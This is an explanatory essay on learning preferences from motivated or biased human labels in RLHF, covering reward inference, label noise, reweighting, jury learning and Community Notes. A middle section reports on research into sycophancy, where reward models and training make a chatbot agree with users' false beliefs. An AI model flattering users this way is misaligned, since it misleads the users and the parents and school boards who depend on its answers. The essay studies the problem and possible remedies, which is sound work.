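*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the difficulty extends to every kind of bias. It describes a person by a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

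The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. A teacher who always chooses the better answer may want that answer and judge well. She may want the worse answer but consistently mistake the better one for it. Or she may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations fit every label she will give, so collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish them. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

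When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the theory that a teacher wants the opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the true one. The fixed rule has close to the shortest description possible. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that a realistic account is longer is a conjecture, and the argument also assumes a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short.

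Having several descriptions that fit the evidence is a bigger problem for an AI system that serves the teacher than for a physicist who wants only predictions. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and do without laws of nature, and this description might also be short. Few people would conclude that nobody can learn the laws of nature by observation, so the argument about rewards might seem to prove too much. But the physicist can use either description to make predictions, while the AI system has to act on one of the possible rewards. If it has no way to choose between them, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

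Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs what they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people often agree when they judge one another's motives. With a suitable assumption, the method can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a model that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. We can reasonably assume that travellers know roughly how to get where they are going, but it is much less safe to assume that teachers are roughly rational when judging whether a machine can do their job.

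### Estimating wants, beliefs and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes the assumptions explicit. It lists ways a person might go wrong, gives each combination of wants, beliefs and biases a prior probability, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the person's actions.

In their examples, simulated people look for lunch on a small grid. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. The program infers that she either acts very erratically or prefers the cafe but did not foresee the temptation.

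In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes a detour to avoid the doughnut shop on the other. The program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, whereas a version that doesn't account for temptation gives doughnuts as her preference. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought that she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. She is invented, so these people can't know her true preference either, and the comparison shows only that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's.

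The possible explanations also include false beliefs. If a noodle shop along the detour is closed, the person may have gone that way because she thought it was open. The program keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

Wishful thinking is not on the list, because Evans and colleagues assign starting probabilities to wants and beliefs independently. A developer could add f to the program, but the motivated teacher and her well-read colleague would still fit the labels equally well. The developer would have to choose between them based on an initial guess about how common motives are, and that guess would have to come from something other than the labels, such as an experiment.

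*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work, including that of Evans and colleagues, also assumes that a person's way of choosing is fixed over time. A teacher who learns more about AI tutors while labelling answers may gradually become more sceptical, and a program that assumes fixed beliefs could wrongly attribute this change to a motive.

### What stakes and neutral items add

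Randomly assigned stakes supply some of the missing information because they change f without changing the evidence. If a bonus doubles f in favour of A for half the annotators and in favour of B for the rest, an honest belief of 0.40 becomes 0.57 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The earlier stake calculation then recovers the honest 0.40, provided the bonuses are equally strong and affect nothing else. A neutral item helps only if the annotators' knowledge and general leanings would have produced the same gap on both items.

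Qiao tested how a stake in the answer affects judgment, using a laboratory task where participants had no outside knowledge to draw on. A computer selected one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a coloured ball from it. Participants saw the colour and reported how likely it was that the ball came from X. They knew the mix of colours in each urn under two possible arrangements, but not which arrangement the computer was using. In some rounds they earned the same amount whichever urn was selected, and in others they earned more if it was X.

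The higher payment raised the reported belief in X by an average of 1.7 percentage points. For someone who starts at 50%, f is then about 1.07 times as large in the better-paid state, far below the 2 in the teacher's example. But the effect varied greatly between people. More than 60% of participants gave weight to both arrangements, and their beliefs rose by about 0.5 points. About 17% relied on whichever arrangement best fitted the colour they had seen, and their beliefs rose by 8.4 points. A different statistical analysis put about a third of participants in this second group, which still reacted more strongly than the first.

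A small motive can have a large effect on such people because it can change which explanation they accept. Suppose that pupils with AI tutors do badly in a trial. The trial may have been fair, or the school may have given the tutors to its weakest pupils. In a fair trial, a result this bad has a probability of 0.7 if tutors can't replace teachers and 0.2 if they can. If the weakest pupils got the tutors, the probability is 0.5 in both cases. For a teacher who starts out undecided about whether tutors can replace teachers, the result is slightly more probable under the second explanation (0.50) than under the first (0.45), so she accepts the second and stays undecided.

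As her motive grows, her belief that tutors can't replace teachers rises slowly to 0.60. Once f is more than 1.5 times as large in the welcome state, a fair trial seems to her the better explanation, and her belief jumps to 0.84. A developer who measured her motive on a question with only one plausible explanation would not predict the jump.

### What annotators believe about the AI they are training

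Beliefs can change preference labels even when annotators have no stake in the outcome. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested whether labels depend on what people think an AI system can do. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, supposedly to improve it. In each pair, one video showed faster driving that could end badly if the car copied it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more careful driving. Beforehand, a random third of the participants watched the car drive well, another third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw neither video.

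People who saw the crash chose careful driving more often than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of the two groups, the one who saw the crash leans more towards careful driving about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video.

The analysis covered 46 people in each group, out of 259 recruited, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the crash also wrote less favourably about the car's abilities, as rated by GPT-4, which supports the idea that the videos changed their beliefs. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car, and that would change the labels in the same way.

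False beliefs of this kind can harm training. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a grid with a cliff, and labellers who assumed it made random moves at a certain rate. An agent that made no random moves earned an average of 7.92 when the labeller knew this, and 3.47 when the labeller thought half its moves were random. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but when a tenth of the agent's moves were random, labellers who assumed none were produced a better result than labellers who knew the true rate, at 3.11 against 1.47.

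The same kind of belief affects labels about AI tutors. Advice to hand a class over to an AI tutor is good only if the tutor can teach, so a teacher who doubts that will rate the advice lower. The driving study didn't vary what participants stood to gain, so it can't show how often such doubts come from wanting to keep one's job.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a way to use labels that rest on false beliefs. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping the ball. Similarly, if a teacher prefers answer A because she believes it is backed by a trial that never took place, the developer could treat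 her label as approval of an answer backed by a real trial. This would show what she values in an answer, even if she believed in the trial only because she wanted to. The proposal is theoretical, and the developer would still have to find out what she believed.

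## Whether value learners should correct or keep motivated labels

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. A reward model trained on preference labels is a simple example. A developer who suspects that some labels are motivated can try to remove the motive's effect or let the reward model learn from the labels as they are. The main reason to correct the labels is that most people who will use the chatbot do not share the annotators' stakes. The main reason to keep them unchanged is that people with a lot at stake often know a lot about the subject.

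### How training amplifies a small bias

In the earlier pool, where a fifth of the annotators were teachers, a shared motive raised answer A's score by only about 0.19. Training can turn that into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse the standard method. The best compromise between a high score and staying close to the starting model changes the probability of each answer according to its score:

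new probability ∝ old probability × e^(t·score)

where t is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the model at first gives the sceptical answer about AI tutors half the time. With t = 5 it ends up giving that answer 72% of the time, and with t = 20, 98% of the time, although annotators chose it in only 54.6% of comparisons.

In practice, answers of the same kind have a range of scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes one kind of answer more common exactly when the average of e^(t·score) is higher for that kind than for the rest. For answers that agree with a user's false belief,

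change in share = p·(1 − p)·(M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, and each M is the average of e^(t·score) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers or all answers. If the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training, p·(1 − p) is close to zero and training changes little. When t is small, comparing the average scores is enough to tell whether agreement will become more common. When t is large, the highest scores largely determine each M, so a few agreeing answers with unusually high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

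If the Bradley-Terry model fits annotators' choices, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of corrections has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing agreement. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model agree less.

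Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement with the user's wrong answer on those questions and reduced it on the others.

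Their remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/t)·ln(M_agree / M_correct)

or zero if that number is negative. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one changes the trained model least. They have not trained a model with it, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal.

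The penalty needs a program that detects agreement, which can mistake a neutral answer for a mild endorsement. A model trained against this program may also learn to flatter in ways the program misses. Contested questions pose a bigger obstacle, because someone has to know that the belief is false. For example, nobody can apply the penalty to the sceptical answer about AI tutors without first deciding that the answer is wrong.

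### What accuracy scores miss

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with annotators on pairs of answers it has not seen. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice, yet it reversed the model's preference in 11% of pairs. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion.

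Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the selected answers with an undamaged one. When half of the labels had been randomly swapped, the selected answers were no better than randomly chosen ones, but the damaged model gave its selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

One variation on random swaps is closer to motivated labeling because it swaps the pairs with the smallest score gaps, where a motive changes the most labels. Swapping the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. A motive of strength 1 would do less damage than Wu's swaps because it moves an even split to 73% rather than reversing every label. But it could be harder to notice, because test pairs normally come from the same pool of annotators as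 the training pairs. A shared motive then biases both, and a reward model that has learned the motive may even score better on the test.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a correction that does not require a known answer to every question. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β, which stands for the annotator's rationality and works like the effort θ in the earlier model of hidden test questions. Developers normally use one β for every label. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model read the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. They then set

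β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

The researchers tested this on questions that have a known best answer but tempt people into well-known reasoning errors. They generated the labels instead of collecting them from people, and made three out of four favour the biased answer. A language model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With the adjusted β, it was right 67.6% of the time. The gains were large for the biases that the judging model recognised well and almost zero for those it could hardly recognise.

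Motives would be harder to recognise on contested questions, because a teacher can prefer A without making any error of reasoning. The labels alone won't reveal the motive either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly proves that comparisons alone cannot separate inattention and default choices from quality.

Lowering β can also overcorrect, because it treats a biased label as a random one. Suppose two answers are equally good and 73 of 100 teachers choose A. The judge suspects those 73 labels, which match the teachers' interests, and leaves the other 27 alone. A β of 0.37 for the suspect labels would make the two scores equal. With a β of 0.1, the reward model would score A about 1.8 below B, an error nearly twice as large as the original bias and in the opposite direction. The developer would already have to know how strong the motive is to choose the right β.

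### The case for keeping the labels

Annotators with a stake in a question have often spent years dealing with it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that developers who average away disagreement lose knowledge, and that marginalised people tend to suffer most from the loss. For example, women may judge slurs about prostitution better than men, but they also have an interest in getting the slurs removed, so a filter that removes motivated labels might discard theirs first. A classifier trained on the remaining labels would leave the slurs online, where they hurt women.

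Part of the argument comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy that holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Standpoint theorists think people gain special knowledge by reflecting together on the problems their group faces, so not every member has it, and outsiders who take part can gain it too. The theory is about marginalised groups, which may not include teachers, but its point about experience applies to them too. A teacher who has discussed AI tutors with colleagues and pupils probably has more to contribute than one who has only worried about the tutors.

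Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters even on questions that aren't subjective, contrary to a common assumption. Medical experts disagree about how to label clinical data, and their differences can contain information that a majority vote would discard. One-sidedness can even help a group, because when people argue, each side looks for evidence for its own view and faults in the other's. Groups that disagree do better on some logic puzzles.

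That benefit depends on people exchanging reasons, which annotators who label alone don't do. Having a stake in the outcome also doesn't guarantee knowledge. An investor in a tutoring company may have as much to gain as a teacher has to lose, without having seen a classroom in years. The argument therefore supports protecting what interested people know more than it supports protecting their motives, and Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only relevant disagreement.

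*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to keep dissenting labels and still reach a decision. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women. The system then fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description and predicts their votes. It does this 100 times and uses the median result.

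Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design 12-person juries to judge comments for toxicity, and could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, non-white people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the original annotators. The new juries changed about 14% of decisions, mostly on comments that had already divided annotators. Many moderators gave more seats to groups that the comments targeted or that had relevant experience, so they treated having a stake more as a qualification than as a conflict of interest.

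A would get an expected 54% of the votes from a jury of 12 with two teachers, and 62% from one with six. The developer can't learn from the system how many teachers the jury should have, or whether they vote from knowledge or self-interest. But the developer has to choose a number and can be asked to defend it. A developer could also pack the jury, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it.

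### Wanting to believe something and wanting it to be so

Another argument for keeping motivated labels is that motives reveal what people care about, which is what a value learner is meant to learn. The teacher leans towards A because she values her work, and correcting for this would remove evidence that she does.

But her label is a poor guide to what would help her. She wants to keep her job more than she wants to hear that it is safe, just as someone with chest pain wants a healthy heart more than reassurance. If AI tutors can't do her job, she will keep it. If they can, a chatbot that denies it gives her only a comforting belief, and she may turn down retraining that she would have taken had she known the truth.

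The developer can separate the two wishes by asking the teacher whether she would want the chatbot to give this answer even if it were false. If she says no, the developer can record that she values her job and correct the factual claim. Some people will say yes. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinkers enjoy hopeful beliefs, and a dying patient may prefer not to hear the odds. That is a real preference about the conversation, and a chatbot can respect it by omitting the odds without saying anything false. But the patient is choosing only for herself, while the teacher's label influences what the chatbot tells parents and school boards, who may not want comfort.

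The strength of the teacher's motive is also a poor measure of how much she cares about her work. Her label may lean heavily towards A because she cares a great deal, or because she persuades herself easily. A developer who wants to know how much teachers value their work would learn more by asking them.

### Correcting facts and keeping values

One compromise is to correct motivated labels on questions of fact and keep them on questions of value. Applied crudely, this would discard the knowledge that Fazelpour and Fleisher want to protect, since people with a stake may know facts that others don't. The developer would do better to ask annotators for their reasons and check those reasons, in order to keep true observations even if a motive prompted them.

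Many questions also mix the two. The answer to "Can AI tutors replace teachers?" depends on how much pupils learn and on what a teacher is for. The developer would have to split it into separate questions before applying the rule, and collect labels for each.

### Recording the motive beside the label

A developer can keep the original label, store an estimate of the motive with it, and train the reward model with or without the correction. The developer can then undo a mistaken correction and see how uncertain the estimate is. In the earlier comparison with pharmacists, 70% of teachers chose the sceptical answer about AI tutors, and the estimated effect of the motive was roughly 0.3 to 1.0 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 63% in favour of the sceptical answer, while subtracting 1.0 leaves 46%, so the correction could change which answer is ahead. A developer who had stored only the corrected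 label would not see this. However, the estimate describes teachers as a group and may be wrong for any one of them.

Annotators can supply some of this information themselves. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested "reflexive annotating" with 30 crowd workers. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and noted which parts of their identity mattered for each passage and why. The resulting record for each judgment can show that someone's gender influenced one rating and her income another.

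Some workers changed their minds. One called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that requiring native English speakers could exclude people who spoke the language perfectly. Others wrote about the limits of their own experience. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reflection reduces motivated judgments. Reflection may not help, since forensic experts who knew about bias in their field often thought they were immune to it.

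Reflection also has drawbacks. Workers took an average of 32 minutes to complete the task for two texts. Some found it painful to recall discrimination or uncomfortable to think about their privileges, and some gave minimal or irrelevant answers. Arzberger and colleagues also found some performative answers, and warn that combining several personal details could identify an annotator. A teacher might find it awkward if her employer saw a record of her fear of losing her job to software. A shorter, optional question about which answer she hopes is true would be more practical for routine work.

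### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users write corrections to misleading posts and publishes those that people with opposing views find helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater·f_note

Ratings run from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful. μ is a baseline, i_rater measures how generous the rater is, and the product of the two f terms is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. i_note measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X uses it to decide what to publish. This term corresponds to q in the earlier formula, and the product of the f terms corresponds to m·s.

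Suppose μ is 0.4, teachers rate one answer about AI tutors 0.9, and salesmen of tutoring software rate it 0.3. If the model places the two groups equally far from the centre, the answer has an i_note of 0.2 and a viewpoint effect of 0.3. Another answer, which both groups rate 0.7, has an i_note of 0.3 and ranks higher. In a pool with four teachers for every salesman, the first answer would have had the higher plain average, 0.78 to 0.70.

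*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such a score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note, and the i_note calculated from those predictions would be the reward. X already does something related by giving its AI note writer extra training on Community Notes data to produce notes that people will find helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all judged AI-written notes more favourably than human-written ones, by about 10 percentage points in the centre.

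Notes with broad appeal can still be false. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups manipulated which notes appeared, and an argument that the system pushes minority raters towards the majority view.

The method also corrects a motive only if someone in the pool has the opposite one. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler rule that ranks each statement by its lowest approval in any group. If the two answers about AI tutors are equally good, 73% of teachers and 50% of other people choose A. The lowest approval is then 50% for A and 27% for B, so A wins because of the teachers' motive. Adding a group of salesmen with an equally strong motive for B lowers A's figure to 27% as well,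 and the two answers tie.

The system also has to account for the right division among raters. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the Community Notes formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differ along at least two dimensions. One is left versus right, and the researchers interpret the other as trust in institutions. X's model has only one dimension. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left and right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but a one-dimensional model can't show that people at one end of the second dimension found them helpful.

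The opposite error is also possible with motives. If teachers are spread evenly between left and right, their preference for A raises its approval on both sides, and a model that checks only for political disagreement would treat the effect of their shared motive as evidence of A's quality.

### Rules that make misreporting pointless

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also shows that, with k labellers, no training method that removes the incentive for strategic labels can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest average benefit the labellers could have had, or 1% with 100 labellers. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and in the worst case everyone else dislikes the result.

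The paper's own method avoids this worst case by making stronger assumptions and accepting that labellers have a small incentive to lie. It estimates the weight each labeller gives to each feature of the answers, then takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Suppose one feature is praise for teachers, and five labellers give it weights of −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the last labeller exaggerates and reports 100, the average rises from 0.14 to about 20, but the median stays at 0.2.

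Labellers gain less from misreporting as they judge more examples, and with enough labellers and examples the result approaches the best possible one. This requires each labeller to judge a wide enough range of examples and the model to be able to change each feature of its answers independently. Warmth and length, for example, may be hard to separate.

The median protects against exaggeration by a few labellers, but not against a sincere motive that most labellers share. If three of the five labellers are teachers who honestly overrate praise for their profession, the median will be a teacher's weight or close to one.

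### One teacher, two questions

Suppose the developer divides the original question and first asks whether pupils learn as much algebra from an AI tutor as from a teacher. The teacher picks the answer that says they don't. If good trials show that they do, the developer can correct her label and use the agreement penalty to stop the chatbot from endorsing her belief. If the evidence is unclear, her reasons are more useful than her vote. She might say that pupils who fall behind stop logging in, so a trial that tests only those who finish the course will make the tutor look better than it is. A researcher can check this against attendance records. If she is right, the point should stay in the data, even if she hoped it was true. A salesman's agreement would be further evidence that it isn't just wishful thinking.

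The developer then asks whether a school should replace some of its teachers with AI tutors to save money, if pupils learn equally well either way. No trial can settle that, so the agreement penalty should not apply. The developer should keep the teacher's label, along with those of pupils, parents and taxpayers, and the percentages for each group. A jury could give each group a stated number of seats, and the median rule could limit the influence of anyone who exaggerates.

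The teacher may still have persuaded herself of a principle because it protects her job. If she says that schools need human contact, the developer can apply the earlier check for double standards and ask her whether pharmacies need it too. Even if she is defending her own interest, that interest counts because losing a job is a real harm. But the developer should record it as a harm to teachers, not as evidence about what is good for pupils.

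### Who decides, and what a wrong flag costs

In most of these methods, the developer decides which questions are factual and which labels are suspect, or chooses the language model that does so. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend their method by arguing that it applies only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. No comparable body of evidence exists about motives in preference labelling.

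The developer may also have a stake in how judgments are classified. A company that sells AI tutors benefits if it classifies teachers' doubts as motivated and its own employees' optimism as knowledge. It would be safer for people without an interest in the product to decide the classification and write it down before anyone sees the labels. The groups affected should be able to challenge it, as Gordon and colleagues suggest for juries. Where reviewers can't agree whether a question is one of fact or value, keeping the original label and noting the dispute at least allows the label to be corrected later.

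Even a good detector will often flag labels wrongly, since about 50 of the 73 teachers in the earlier example would have chosen A without a motive. A detector that is right 80% of the time would flag about 18 of the 23 motivated labels and 10 of the 50 others, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. If only one label in ten were motivated, the same detector would flag 8 motivated labels and 18 others in every hundred, so most of its flags would be wrong.

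In Horter and colleagues' simulations, lowering β did more good than harm even when the judge was right only 57% of the time, but the margin was small. They measured the benefit as the extra weight that unbiased labels received when the judge was right, and the harm as the extra weight that biased labels received when it was wrong. The ratio of benefit to harm was 1.84 with the original judge and 1.12 with the worst one. This ratio compares the average effect of one right judgment with that of one wrong judgment, so a developer also has to consider how often each occurs and who is harmed.

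Suppose that the teachers' whole preference for A comes from what they have seen in classrooms, but the developer mistakes it for a motive and subtracts it. If teachers make up a fifth of the pool, A's score falls by about 0.19, as much as an uncorrected motive would have raised it. Training amplifies either error. The mistaken correction also removes the warning about pupils who stop logging in, and those pupils may never learn why the school board did not hear it. If teachers find that admitting an interest makes their labels count for less, they have a reason to hide it the next time a developer asks.
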